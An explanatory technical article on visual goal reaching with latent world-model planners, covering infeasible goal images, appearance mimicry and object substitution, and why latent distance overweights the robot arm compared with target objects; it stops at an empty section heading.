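# Appearance mimicry and object substitution when a goal image cannot be reached

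## How a planner pursues a goal image, and what makes the goal infeasible

In visual goal reaching, a person tells a robot or simulated agent what to do by showing it a photograph of the finished result, called the goal image. Software predicts the outcomes of the agent's possible actions, compares each with the goal image, and picks the actions whose predicted outcome is closest. A new task can be set with a single picture, without a hand-written reward or retraining.

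Most current systems compare embeddings instead of pictures. A neural network called an encoder turns each image into an embedding, which is a list of numbers or one list for each small patch of the image. The latent distance between two images is the distance between their embeddings. A world model predicts the next embedding from the current one and an action. A latent planner uses the world model to search for the actions whose predicted final embedding is closest to the goal image's embedding.

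A latent planner searches for the available outcome closest to the goal image, whether or not the agent can bring about the pictured state. If the agent cannot, the closest outcome may be appearance mimicry, a scene that looks like the goal image to the encoder but lacks what the person who set the goal wanted. No published experiment seems to have given a latent planner an impossible goal image and counted how often this happens. The reasons to expect it are how the planners work and evidence from related settings. The success rates below all come from tasks the agent could in principle complete.

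### The planning loop

Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, wrote out the loop in a form that most later systems share.

1. The encoder converts the current camera image and the goal image into embeddings, z₀ and z_g.
2. The planner draws a batch of random action sequences, each T steps long, from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.
3. The world model steps through each sequence and predicts the embedding at its end, ẑ_T.
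4. The planner computes a cost for each sequence, the squared distance between ẑ_T and z_g.
5. It keeps the few sequences with the lowest cost, refits the mean and spread of the Gaussian to them, and goes back to step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
6. The agent carries out the first actions of the resulting plan, takes a new picture and starts again from step 1.

In symbols the cost is

C = ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖²

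The planner compares the two lists of numbers by subtracting one from the other, squaring each difference and adding up the squares. If the encoder produces a list for every patch, the planner usually averages over patches. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) describes a typical case, with 256 patches in a 16-by-16 grid and 1,280 numbers for each patch. The planner ranks candidate plans by this result alone, as *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) states explicitly.

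Steps 2 to 5 are the cross-entropy method, a general way to search by repeated sampling. The first batch is close to random. Each refit moves the Gaussian toward the actions that scored well and usually narrows it, so later batches explore variations on the better plans. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, drew 300 sequences per round and kept the best 30, for up to 30 rounds on their block-pushing task, or up to 9,000 imagined futures for one plan. They also note that the method can settle on a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best available.

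Step 6 is called model predictive control. The agent looks again before it replans, so one wrong prediction doesn't necessarily ruin the whole attempt.

No step in the loop checks whether the agent can reach the goal. Some candidate always has the lowest cost, so the planner always returns a plan. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared many versions of this design in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* They acknowledge that they search for actions "without theoretical guarantees on the feasibility of the plan", and keep the word "planning" because the field uses it.

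### Three planners

DINO-WM, by Zhou and colleagues, uses an existing image encoder, DINOv2, unchanged and trains only the world model on recordings of the task. The encoder divides each image into a 14-by-14 grid of patches and represents each patch with 384 numbers. The system reached 90% of its goals on Push-T, a simulated task in which a small round pusher slides a T-shaped block across a flat surface.

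LeWorldModel (LeWM) trains its encoder and world model together on the task recordings. It compresses each image into 192 numbers, which makes planning up to 48 times faster than in DINO-WM, so a complete plan takes less than one second. With joint training, the encoder might learn to give every image nearly the same embedding, because identical embeddings are trivial to predict. Maes and colleagues prevent this with a second training term that spreads the embeddings into a Gaussian distribution.

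V-JEPA 2-AC runs on real robot arms. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) added a world model to a video encoder and trained the world model on under 62 hours of robot recordings. They then tested it on Franka arms in two laboratories absent from those recordings. The planner minimizes the sum of absolute differences between the two embeddings, whereas DINO-WM and LeWM use squared differences. Terver and colleagues tried both and got better results with squared differences. The V-JEPA 2-AC planner scored 800 samples in each of ten rounds, which took 16 seconds per action. A rival planner built on a video-generation model needed four minutes per action with a tenth of the samples.

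The robot picked up a cup and put it down in the right place in 80% of trials, averaged over the two laboratories, and did the same with a box in 65%. Each laboratory ran ten trials per object. The researchers gave the robot three goal images for this task, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The planner pursued the first for four steps, the second for ten and the third for four. When the robot only had to grasp the object, and was given one goal image, it succeeded in 65% of trials with the cup and 25% with the box. Assran and colleagues attribute the differences between objects to imprecise control, such as fingers that miss the rim of the cup or open too little for the box.

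### The encoders

The encoder determines which differences between two scenes add to the cost. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, measured latent distances with LeWM's own encoder and with five other ways of representing an image:

- Raw pixels involve no encoder and no training. The distance compares the colour values of two images position by position.
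- DINOv2, from Meta, learns from photographs without labels or captions. One copy of the network learns to match the output of a second, slowly changing copy that receives a different view of the same photograph.
- CLIP, from OpenAI, learns from images paired with captions. Training pulls the embedding of an image toward that of its own caption and away from those of other captions.
- SigLIP, from Google, also learns from images and captions, but its training treats every possible pairing as a separate yes-or-no decision on whether the two belong together.
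- V-JEPA 2, from Meta, learns from more than a million hours of internet video. Training hides parts of a clip, and the network learns to predict the embeddings of the hidden parts from the visible ones.

*V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, March 2026) introduced a successor to the last of these, designed to produce better features for individual patches.

### When a goal image is infeasible

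A goal image is infeasible when no available sequence of actions can produce it in the present scene within the allowed time. Requiring an exact pixel match would make practically any photograph infeasible, because light and sensor noise change from one moment to the next. Researchers therefore judge success by the physical state, within a tolerance. For example, a block counts as in place when its position and angle are close enough to those in the image.

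The usual tests deliberately exclude infeasible goals. Maes and colleagues take the starting image and a later goal image from the same recording, which ensures that some sequence of actions leads from one to the other. Zhou and colleagues chose Push-T goals that the pusher could reach within 25 steps. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) follows the same practice but notes that in real use the goal image would typically come from a single human demonstration or a program that generates sub-goals. Neither source guarantees that the goal is reachable, since the demonstration may be hours old and a generated image may never have matched any real scene.

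Whether a goal image is feasible depends on both the image and the robot's situation, so the same photograph can be an easy goal in one kitchen and an impossible one in another. The most obvious limit is what the scene contains. Suppose a photograph shows a blue mug on a coaster, but somebody has since put the mug in the dishwasher and closed the door. If the robot cannot open the dishwasher, nothing it does to the objects on the table will reproduce the photograph.

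The agent's body is another limit on which goals it can reach. Zhou and colleagues also tested pushing with blocks shaped like Tetris pieces. A pusher on a flat surface can slide and turn such a block but cannot flip it over, so it cannot reach a goal image that shows an L-shaped piece as its own mirror image. A hand that could lift the piece could do this easily.

Other goals are physically impossible for any agent, as when the goal image shows an intact glass and the glass is already in pieces. A goal can also become infeasible during an attempt. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) reports that in a simulated task called Cup, with goals forty steps away, planning failed in 38% to 52% of trials, depending on the training method, mostly because of irreversible events. The paper attributes the problem to embeddings that mix tipped cups with upright ones, so little steers the planner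 away from tipping the cup.

A goal image can be unreachable even when the task is possible. If someone knocks the camera after taking the goal photograph, the robot can still put the mug on the coaster, but no movement of the arm will put the edge of the table back where the photograph has it. This may do little harm, because the right outcome can still be the closest reachable match to the goal image. Camera position is also a practical concern for reasons beyond the goal image. Assran and colleagues tried several positions by hand before they found one that worked across all their experiments.

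A goal image can also be infeasible because the planner has too few actions to reach it. V-JEPA 2-AC moves the gripper at most about 13 centimetres per action, and in the pick-and-place trials it had four actions for the first goal image, or roughly 52 centimetres of travel. If that image had shown the gripper 60 centimetres from its starting position, it would have been infeasible in that stage without a fifth action.

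### Impossible goals and distant goals

A planner can also fail at a goal that is reachable. In a simulated maze, Sakib and colleagues found that LeWM reached 50% of goals 50 steps away but only 13% of goals 200 steps away. They then gave the planner a series of nearby targets along routes from the training recordings, without changing the encoder or the world model. Success at 200 steps rose to 85%, which shows that most of those goals were reachable.

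Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, proved that this can happen even when every prediction is exact and every short search finds its true optimum. Their example places the agent on the curve (s, s²) with the goal at s = 2, so that the squared distance to the goal is

D(s) = (s − 2)² + (s² − 4)²

At s = −1.5 the distance is about 15.3. The only route to the goal runs forward along the curve, where the distance rises to about 20.6 near s = −0.3 before falling to zero. A planner that searches only five small actions ahead doesn't get past the rise, so it stays where it is because every available move scores worse.

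Trained planners behave in much the same way. Across four simulated tasks, Liu and colleagues measured a mean success rate of 9.2% when the planner aimed at the final goal and 59.8% when it aimed at nearby frames from recordings. Two rounds of the cross-entropy method with a nearby target beat thirty rounds with the final goal on every task, so extra search did not make up for a distant target. On Push-T, 100 of the 125 failures with the final goal ended in a stall, with little relevant motion toward the end. An agent given an impossible goal may also stall, so it will not necessarily produce a look-alike.

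Within the planning loop, a distant goal is hard to distinguish from an infeasible one, because in both cases the distance to the goal image stops falling while it is still well above zero. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) tested LeWM's released weights and concluded that latent distance is a poor guide to whether the agent can reach a state. Better intermediate targets can make a distant goal reachable, but they can't help when the goal requires a mug that is no longer in the room.

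The planner of Sakib and colleagues matches the goal image to the recorded frame with the nearest embedding, then looks for a route to that frame. Given an infeasible goal, it would look for a route to whichever recorded scene looked most similar. If it found no recorded route, it would aim directly at the goal image instead of rejecting the goal.

### Appearance mimicry and object substitution

In the earlier example, the blue mug is in the dishwasher and the robot has a photograph of the mug on its coaster. A blue tea tin of about the same height stands on the counter. The robot sets the tin on the coaster and moves its arm back to where it appears in the photograph. From across the room, the table now looks much as it did in the photograph, but the owner has a tin instead of the mug they wanted.

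This is object substitution, the kind of appearance mimicry in which a different object stands in for the intended one. The robot could have mimicked the photograph in other ways, such as matching the position of its arm and every other dish while leaving the coaster bare, or holding the gripper where it blocked the camera's view of the coaster. Dropping the tin on the floor would have been an ordinary failure rather than mimicry.

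Whether an outcome counts as mimicry depends on what the person wanted, which the photograph doesn't show. If there had been a second blue mug on the counter, putting it on the coaster would have satisfied someone who wanted any mug for coffee, but it would have been a substitution for someone who wanted their own mug back. The picture and the latent distance would be the same in both cases. For the same reason, mimicry can occur even when the goal is feasible. A robot could put the tin on the coaster while the right mug was within reach.

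## What distance minimization selects when the goal is out of reach

Let R be the set of scenes that the agent's actions can bring about, E the encoder and g the goal image. A planner with perfect predictions and unlimited search would end in the scene

s* = argmin ‖E(s) − E(g)‖², over all s in R

Distance minimization picks the reachable scene whose embedding is nearest to the goal's. If the goal is feasible, the set of reachable scenes, R, includes the pictured scene, give or take some sensor noise and a few millimetres of misplacement. That scene's distance is close to zero, so it is chosen over every look-alike that the encoder can tell apart from it. If the goal is infeasible, the pictured scene is not in R, so minimization picks some other scene, and nothing in the formula requires that scene to be useful.

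Industrial control has a close equivalent. *Model Predictive Control for setpoint tracking* (Limon, Ferramosca and colleagues, 2024) describes controllers that steer a measured quantity to a requested value, called the setpoint. The controller works towards an artificial setpoint that the plant can always reach, and its objective includes a penalty, called the offset cost, for the gap between the artificial setpoint and the requested one. If the requested value is unreachable, the plant settles at the reachable value with the lowest offset cost. One example system can hold any value between −1 and 1, so a request for 3 would bring it to about 1. An engineer chooses the offset cost and knows what it measures, and Limon and colleagues require it to have a single best value. In a latent planner, the encoder's distance takes the place of the offset cost, and two very different scenes can be about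 equally near the goal.

*Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an ideal distance as the smallest number of steps to the goal, or infinity if the goal is unreachable. When the goal is unreachable, every scene the planner can reach is infinitely far from it, so a planner using this distance would have no reason to prefer one scene over another. Latent distance is always finite, so it still ranks those scenes.

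Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* that many planning agents assume their targets are reachable. In their test game, an agent that picks up a sword can never put it down, so it can no longer reach any state without the sword. An agent that misjudges this can plan a route to the final reward through one of those states. Zhao and colleagues study intermediate targets that the agent generates for itself, not goal images from a person.

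### The missing red mug

All the numbers in this example are invented. A goal image shows a red mug on a coaster and a blue mug by the kettle. Somebody has since taken the red mug away, but the blue one is still by the kettle. Suppose only two places in the picture contribute to the distance.

| Final scene | Distance at the coaster | Distance by the kettle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red mug on the coaster (no longer possible) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
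| Coaster empty, blue mug left alone | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Blue mug on the coaster | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Blue mug on the coaster, if the gap by the kettle costs more | 3 | 7 | 10 |

While the red mug was available, putting it on the coaster gave the smallest distance. Without it, putting the blue mug on the coaster gives a distance of 5, compared with 9 for leaving the coaster empty. The 5 is made up of 3 for the wrong colour and 2 for the gap where the blue mug used to be. In the last row, the encoder reacts more strongly to that gap, perhaps because the mug takes up more of the picture there. This raises the total for moving the blue mug to 10, so the planner does best by leaving everything where it is, at 9.

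More generally, let the absence cost A be the distance that the empty coaster causes, and the identity cost I the distance that the wrong object causes there. The displacement cost D is the change in distance at the place the substitute came from. Object substitution beats doing nothing when

I + D < A

The condition can also be written D < A − I, where D is the damage by the kettle and A − I is the improvement at the coaster.

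D isn't always positive. If the blue mug came from a cupboard outside the frame, D would be zero. If it stood where the goal image shows a bare worktop, D would be negative, because moving it would remove a mismatch there. The size of I depends on the encoder. An encoder that is barely sensitive to colour makes I small, while another might put a wrong object farther from the goal than an empty coaster. In that case I exceeds A, and substitution reduces the distance to the goal only if D is negative enough to outweigh the difference.

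The condition compares only two outcomes and leaves out the arm, which is usually also in the image. The planner would choose any third outcome with a smaller distance to the goal image, such as a red bowl on the coaster or a gripper held in front of the coaster.

Adding the coaster's and the kettle's shares of the distance also assumes that a change near one object has a negligible effect on the embedding at the other. With squared differences, the total is a sum over patches, so the shares add up. (Averaging divides every total by the same number and doesn't change the order.) But encoders such as DINOv2 mix information between patches, so a gap by the kettle may also alter the embedding at the coaster.

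The assumption is weaker for an encoder like LeWM's, which produces a single list of numbers for the whole image. Suppose the wrong colour shifts the embedding by a vector u, the vacated place shifts it by v, and the two shifts combine by simple addition. The squared distance is then

‖u + v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² + 2u·v

The last term is zero only if the two shifts are at right angles. With ‖u‖² = 3 and ‖v‖² = 2, it can range from about −4.9 to 4.9, so the blue mug's total can range from about 0.1 to 9.9. At 9.9, the empty coaster would have the lower total. Predicting what a particular planner will do requires encoding the complete scenes instead of adding up separate squared distances.

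### Reaching the look-alike

The nearest scene matters only if the planner finds the actions that lead to it. Like the route to a distant goal, substitution passes through scenes that are farther from the goal image than the starting scene. To put the blue mug on the coaster, the robot first has to pick it up. While the mug is in the air, the coaster and the place by the kettle are both empty, so the distance is 9 + 2 = 11 even before counting the mug in the gripper. A planner whose predictions end at that point chooses to stand still, because that keeps the distance at 9.

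Even with perfect predictions, a planner can often fail to reach a target beyond its planning horizon. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested planners on sixteen tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. In one experiment they replaced the world model with the simulator, which predicts every outcome exactly, and scored plans by the true distance of the hand and the objects from the target. The planner still looked only five steps ahead. It succeeded in 92% of attempts when the target was five steps away and in 41% when it was twenty steps away. The learned model did about as well at twenty steps, with 40%. Beyond the planner's horizon, good and poor plans were hard to distinguish because they received similar scores.

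Expert demonstrations of these tasks took 16 to 53 steps. If a substitution takes about as long, a planner with a short horizon will often fail to find it. In the same experiments, planning further ahead raised success from 30% to 47%, and giving the planner nearby targets from an expert's recording raised it to 76%. Planning further ahead might well also make a planner better at reaching look-alikes, because it searches the same way whether the scene with the lowest distance is the goal or a look-alike.

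A planner can also stall because the scene it has reached really does resemble the goal image. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* describes a simulated task called DotWall, in which a ball has to pass through a doorway to reach a goal in the next room. To rule out prediction errors, the researchers rendered an image of the ball at every permitted position and measured its latent distance to the goal image. With both encoders, I-JEPA and DINOv2, a position across the wall from the goal could be nearer to the goal image than positions farther along the route. Using I-JEPA's distance, the planner solved 21 of 25 cases within one room but only 6 of 25 in which the goal was in the other room. In one example it stayed in the first room until time ran out. The researchers then trained a small network to adjust the embeddings, using the order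 of frames in earlier attempts, and the planner solved 24 of the 25 cases between rooms. All these goals were reachable, but if the doorway had been blocked, a spot against the wall might really have been the nearest available scene to the goal image.

A planner may even move away from the goal. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* measured distances in TwoRoom, a similar task with a dividing wall, using a retrained copy of LeWM. Latent distance stopped rising once the true distance reached about 80 units, and fell slightly beyond about 120. The paper reports that in 26 of 37 failures on distant goals, the agent ended farther from the goal than it began, typically at 1.4 times the original distance. This evidence comes from one simple environment, but it shows that a low latent distance can lead to an outcome that is not a success, a stall, or anything a person would call a look-alike.

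An estimate of reachability would not necessarily prevent substitution. Li and colleagues train an extra output for LeWM that estimates whether the goal is reachable within the remaining steps, and use it to discount the cost of promising plans:

C = C_base × max(m, 1 − λR)

C_base is the latent distance, R is the highest estimated reachability along the plan, λ sets how much that estimate counts, and m is a small minimum. Their training raised success on Wall, another task with two rooms, from 52.8% to 83.6%. But if the estimate is correctly zero for every plan because the red mug is gone, the discount disappears, so C equals C_base and the planner ranks the empty coaster and the blue mug exactly as before. To decline the task, the planner would need a rule for rejecting goals when every estimate is low.

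### Real and falsely predicted resemblance

The mug example takes the planner's predictions to be correct, but the real outcome may be different. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, write the cost of a plan a as

c(a) = c_real(a) + ε(a)

where c(a) uses the predicted final embedding and c_real(a) uses the embedding of the picture taken after the plan has run. The difference ε(a) is the prediction error.

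A resemblance is real if c_real is low, meaning that the encoder places the scene the robot produced near the goal image. This can be a true success or appearance mimicry. A resemblance is falsely predicted if c is low but c_real is high. In that case, the planner selects the plan because its predicted scene is close to the goal image, but the scene the robot actually produces looks much less like the goal.

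Prediction errors can change the planner's choice in the mug example. Suppose sweeping the empty gripper over the coaster would really leave the scene at a distance of 9.5 from the goal image, but the world model predicts a blurred scene at a distance of 4. The planner prefers the sweep to the blue mug, at 5, and the coaster stays empty. Now suppose instead that the red mug is back on the counter, but the model wrongly predicts a distance of 6 for the correct plan. The planner chooses the blue mug, at 5, although the goal is feasible. The planner reliably chooses a true solution with a distance near zero over look-alikes only if the model predicts that solution's outcome accurately.

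Jia and colleagues found errors of this size in Meta-World. They built 112 short tasks from seven kinds of job, such as opening a door or turning on a tap. For each task they took a 30-step stretch of an expert's attempt, used its last frame as the goal, and kept the expert's actions as a known solution. An attempt counted as a full success if the object and the hand both ended within 5 centimetres of their goal positions. With DINO-WM, the cross-entropy method fully solved 45 of the 112 tasks.

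They then ran the plan with the lowest predicted cost from each search. This plan failed on 68 tasks, and in every failure its real cost was higher than predicted, by a median factor of 2.3. The known solution has a real cost of zero because it produces the goal frame exactly, but the model predicted a median cost of 0.58 for it, compared with 0.32 for the plans the search selected. In the door task, the model predicted that the selected plan would swing the door open, but the door stopped about halfway. The predicted cost was 0.79 for that plan and 1.00 for the known solution, and the plan's real cost was 1.67.

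Jia and colleagues used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a cost separates successes from failures. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a lower cost than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 1 means every success has a lower cost than every failure, and 0.5 is chance. With the known solutions left out, the AUROC was 0.94 for real outcomes and 0.54 for predicted ones. The encoder and distance formula were the same in both cases.

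The contrast is sharper when a successful plan is paired with a failed one from the same task. The successful plan had the lower real cost in 98% of pairs, but the lower predicted cost in only 25%. The second figure is below 50% because the search chose plans for their low predicted costs, and many of those plans failed. Other plans came from demonstrations, which had higher predicted costs and succeeded more often.

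A planner that picks the lowest of many noisy estimates tends to pick one with a large error in its favour, an effect statisticians call the optimizer's curse. Jia and colleagues show that when N candidates are about equally good and their errors are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the chosen candidate looks better than it is by about σ√(2 log N). The Meta-World search scored 4,500 candidates per plan, which gives roughly 4σ. The real search is more complicated because each round of candidates depends on the one before.

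More searching can't be relied on to correct such errors. With four times as many samples, the predicted cost fell on 108 of the 112 Meta-World tasks, but the size of the drop was almost unrelated to the change in real cost. Full successes went from 45 to 43 with DINO-WM and from 27 to 34 with JEPA-WM, a similar model from Terver and colleagues, though the JEPA-WM increase could be chance. In a Push-T example from *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026), the search pushed LeWM's predicted cost below that of the expert's actions, from 4.75 to 4.40. As it did, the planned actions drifted away from the expert's, and the largest grew to 2.3 times the expert's largest.

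### Where predictions hold up

Jia and colleagues found nearly the opposite on Push-T. In 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures there, and 23 of JEPA-WM's 28, the known solution had a lower predicted cost than any plan the search had tried, so the planner would have chosen it if the search had found it. The same was true of 19 of 25 failures on Wall, where the agent often stayed on its own side although a path through the door would have scored better. These are search failures, whereas the Meta-World ones are scoring failures, in which the predicted cost ranks a bad plan at least as well as the known solution.

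The difference is partly due to the model. Jia and colleagues kept the Push-T tasks unchanged and degraded the predictor by storing its parameters with fewer bits. Scoring failures made up 22% of DINO-WM's failures at full precision, 80% at 6 bits, and all of them at 3 bits. Unfamiliar objects in view can also spoil predictions. *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows cases in which such objects made the target object disappear from DINO-WM's predictions. If a robot's goal photograph is out of date, the scene may well have changed in other ways too.

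Jia and colleagues also used RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, to test models trained on real-robot recordings. All the failures there were scoring failures, but the tasks were easy. A robot that stood still passed 69 of the 90, and only nine required moving the object more than a centimetre. A test like this can't show whether a planner would swap one mug for another.

These results suggest that when a goal is impossible, a planner with poor predictions will often pursue an outcome that never happens, while one with good predictions is more likely to stall or find a real look-alike. None of the experiments tested this directly. The AUROC of 0.94 also doesn't show that the cost can detect substitution, because a failure in Meta-World meant that the object or the hand was in the wrong place. A cost that rises when a door is left half open may still be nearly the same for a blue mug as for a red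 one.

The distance can also misrank real outcomes. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 300 action sequences from each of 64 starting points per task. They ranked the sequences by the distance from the predicted outcome to the goal, then by the distance from the real outcome to the goal, and compared each ranking with the physical error at the end. They measured agreement with Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. With LeWM, using real instead of predicted outcomes raised the correlation from 0.193 to 0.631 on Push-T, and from 0.464 to 0.975 on Reacher, in which a jointed arm moves to a target pose.

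On Cube, in which a simulated robot arm moves a block, the correlation for LeWM was near zero with either cost. The real cost was also uninformative for the other four kinds of model, including DINO-WM. The candidates all came from the last round of a LeWM search, so many may have ended in similar scenes that were hard to rank. Even so, perfect predictions would not have helped a planner choose among them, because the latent distance was almost unrelated to whether the block was where the goal image showed it.

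## Matching the robot's pose and the layout instead of the object

The result on Cube may be weak because latent distance covers the whole image. Matching the arm and other large things in view can lower the distance a lot, while placing a small object correctly lowers it only a little. The experiments below show what lowers the distance, but they all used feasible goals, so any conclusion about infeasible goals is an inference.

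### Large regions count for more

For an encoder that produces a list of numbers for every patch, the planner's cost is

C = (1/N) Σₚ ‖ẑₚ − zₚ‖²

where N is the number of patches, ẑₚ is the predicted list for patch p, and zₚ is the goal image's list for the same patch. Every patch has equal weight, so an object's influence grows with the number of patches it affects.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each mismatched patch adds 1 to the sum, a mug covers 4 patches, and an arm a few centimetres out of place changes 40 patches. A perfectly posed arm beside an empty coaster then has a total mismatch of 4, while the mug on its coaster with the arm slightly off has a total of 40. The missing mug would outweigh the arm error only if each mug patch added more than 10.

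Anything the agent can't change, such as a new tablecloth, adds about the same distance to every outcome, so it has little effect on which outcome the planner chooses. The arm matters so much because it is large and every action moves it.

Roboticists met this problem before latent planners were common. In visual foresight, a robot predicts future camera frames and chooses actions by comparing those frames with a goal. In *Visual Foresight*, Ebert, Finn and colleagues (2018) warned against using the pixel-by-pixel difference from a goal image as the cost function, because the arm and shadows dominate it. They wrote that planners using it often matched the arm's position and disregarded smaller objects. In one of their alternatives, a person clicked on a point on the object and marked where it should go. The cost was then the expected distance between that point and its destination, so the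 arm's pose did not directly affect it.

The same problem affects tasks with several stages. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Model Predictive Control for Manipulation Planning and Trajectory Generation*, note that a pixel cost function works for a simple task like pushing a button, but when the robot has to take an object from A to B, it usually goes straight to B. They added a second cost function that uses a vision-language model (which interprets images and text together) to pick out the next object the robot should approach.

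### Weighing the arm against the object

Encoders reduce this bias compared with raw pixels but don't remove it. Sakib and colleagues measured it in Meta-World by placing the arm and the object independently. Placing them separately isolates two errors that normally occur together, because a robot that misplaces an object has usually misplaced its hand too. To position the arm, they used inverse kinematics, which calculates the joint angles that put the hand at a chosen point.

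For each placement, they compared two changes to the image: moving the hand 5 cm from its goal position with the object in place, and moving the object off target by the task's success threshold with the hand in place. The exchange rate is the distance caused by the first change divided by the distance caused by the second. When it is above 1, correcting a small hand error lowers the cost more than finishing the task does.

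Sakib and colleagues tried 30 placements in each of eleven tasks and took each task's median. Two tasks only require the arm to reach a position. The other nine involve an object and had the following exchange rates.

| Image representation | Exchange rate across the nine object tasks |
|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 6.3 to 35 |
| Released JEPA-WM planner, which uses DINOv2 patches | 2.6 to 14 |
| DINOv2, SigLIP and V-JEPA 2 | roughly 2 to 14 |
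| CLIP | 1.0 on one task, 1.9 to 16 on the other eight |

CLIP's neutral value came from the plate-slide task, where its distance penalized the two errors equally. This is an exception to the paper's summary that every image distance is far above 1 on all nine tasks.

The ratio depends on the 5 cm displacement. For small movements, squared distance might grow roughly with the square of the displacement. If so, at a ratio of 2.6, leaving the object off target adds as much squared distance as a hand error of about 3.1 cm (5/√2.6). At a ratio of 14, the equivalent hand error is only 1.3 cm. Real embeddings may not behave this smoothly, but the calculation gives a sense of how small a hand error can outweigh a failed task.

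The robot's size explains only part of the bias. In real pairs of start and goal frames, robot patches filled about half the image but accounted for 72% to 79% of the squared feature distance. If the robot filled exactly half, the average robot patch contributed about 2.6 to 3.8 times as much as the average patch elsewhere.

Size may matter even less in Push-T, where the pusher is a small disk. LeWM reached only 5% of goals 150 steps away, often moving the pusher into place but leaving the block behind. Sakib and colleagues compared pairs of states and found that the one with the block closer to its goal pose had the lower latent distance in 54% of pairs, where chance is 50%. They attribute this to the pusher, whose movement dominates the changes in the image. LeWM encodes each image as a single list of numbers, with no separate patches to add up, so the latent distance depends on how far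 each movement shifts that list.

### A position can be readable but carry little weight

The embedding contains the object's position. Sakib and colleagues fitted a linear readout, a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, to predict where the object was. Using the same DINOv2 features as the planner, the readout located the object with an error of 0.14 to 0.77 times the success threshold. This is usually accurate enough to check whether the object was in place.

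A simplified embedding shows how a position can be easy to read and still have little effect on the distance. Let h be the hand's position along a line and o the object's, and let the embedding be

z = h·a + o·b

where a and b are fixed vectors at right angles. If the hand is wrong by Δh and the object by Δo, the squared distance to the goal is

‖a‖²(Δh)² + ‖b‖²(Δo)²

With ‖a‖ = 5 and ‖b‖ = 1, a hand error adds 25 times as much to the squared distance as an equal object error. But taking the dot product of z with b and dividing by ‖b‖² recovers o exactly, wherever the hand is.

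*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* found a similar gap in TwoRoom, which has neither an arm nor an object to move. A linear readout recovered the agent's position almost perfectly (R² = 0.99, where 1 is perfect), but latent distance correlated with true distance at only 0.43. Scoring plans by the distance between decoded positions raised success on distant goals from 26% to 88% without retraining the model.

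Making a quantity easier to read from the latent doesn't necessarily help a planner that still uses latent distance. *Supervise What Decides Success* tested this by adding a linear readout to LeWM during training and removing it afterwards. In the Stack task, the robot places one cube on another, and an attempt succeeds if the hand ends within 2 cm of its goal position and the cube within 4 cm. Training on the hand's position cut its median readout error from 3.15 cm to 0.14 cm. Success rose by 5.9 percentage points in trials that only required moving the hand, but fell by 8.2 points in trials that required moving the cube.

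The final positions show the same trade-off. In cube-moving trials that both models failed, the model trained on the hand finished with its hand closer to the goal than the original model did (3.19 cm away versus 5.07 cm), but with its cube farther away (11.07 cm versus 9.83 cm). Training on the cubes instead had the opposite effect on success in the two kinds of trial.

The weight of each quantity in the distance can't be the whole explanation, though. In a second task, with a coffee machine, training on the object also improved results in the hand-only trials. With a fixed V-JEPA 2 encoder, training on the hand improved the readout but lowered success on Stack from 29.5% to 24.4%, and measuring distance along the directions that encode the hand did not restore the success rate. The paper does not establish the cause.

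### From 0 of 72 to 65 of 72

Sakib and colleagues tested how the bias affects a planner by running JEPA-WM's released cost on six object tasks, with twelve episodes each. They replaced the learned world model with a copy of the simulator, so every predicted outcome was exact. The planner completed 0 of the 72 episodes. It did much better on two control tasks, closing a drawer (100%) and moving the arm to a target past a wall (96%). The search therefore worked when matching the arm was enough, or nearly enough, to finish the task.

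The arm's weight may not be the only reason for the zero. With the released settings, one plan covers 30 steps, and the final goal may be farther away than that. Alrasheed and colleagues found that planners often miss targets beyond their horizon even when every prediction is exact. In an object task, the object doesn't get any closer to matching the goal until the hand touches it, so when the goal is distant, the planner can match little except the arm.

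Sakib and colleagues then kept the cost, the search and the exact predictions, but replaced the final goal image with the frame 20 steps ahead in a demonstration of the same episode. With this target, the planner completed 65 of the 72 episodes. It failed in half the episodes of a pushing task and in only one episode across the other five tasks. The arm's dominance is useful near a recorded frame, because a hand that follows the recorded path along a drawer handle opens the drawer as it did in the recording. But the demonstration already contains the solution, and Sakib and colleagues present the result as an upper bound, not a usable method.

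A nearby target was not enough on Push-T. Sakib and colleagues built routes from recorded frames and also linked frames from different recordings if their embeddings were close. The shortest routes used many of these links, which typically shifted the block by 22 pixels without a recorded push. The median shift across all such links was only 1.2 pixels, so the route search apparently tended to pick the few links where similar embeddings hid a real difference in the block's position. Success at 150 steps was 30% with these routes, compared with 71% with nearer targets along routes that mostly followed recorded pushes.

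The other remedy they tested was a different cost function, a small network trained on states the planner had visited. Before contact it scored the distance from the hand to the object, and after contact the distance from the object to its goal. Mean success on the six tasks rose from zero to 56% after one round of training and 68% after two. Between the two rounds, success at opening a drawer fell from 83% to 25%, while success on the other five tasks improved or stayed the same.

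The 68% success rate also depended on exact predictions. With the learned world model, success fell back to nearly zero because the predicted embeddings did not capture fine contact. Learning a new cost function was not enough by itself either. TEMPO, which estimates how many steps separate two images, still completed none of the 72 episodes because the arm's travel time dominated its estimates.

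### Whether the high AUROC conflicts with these results

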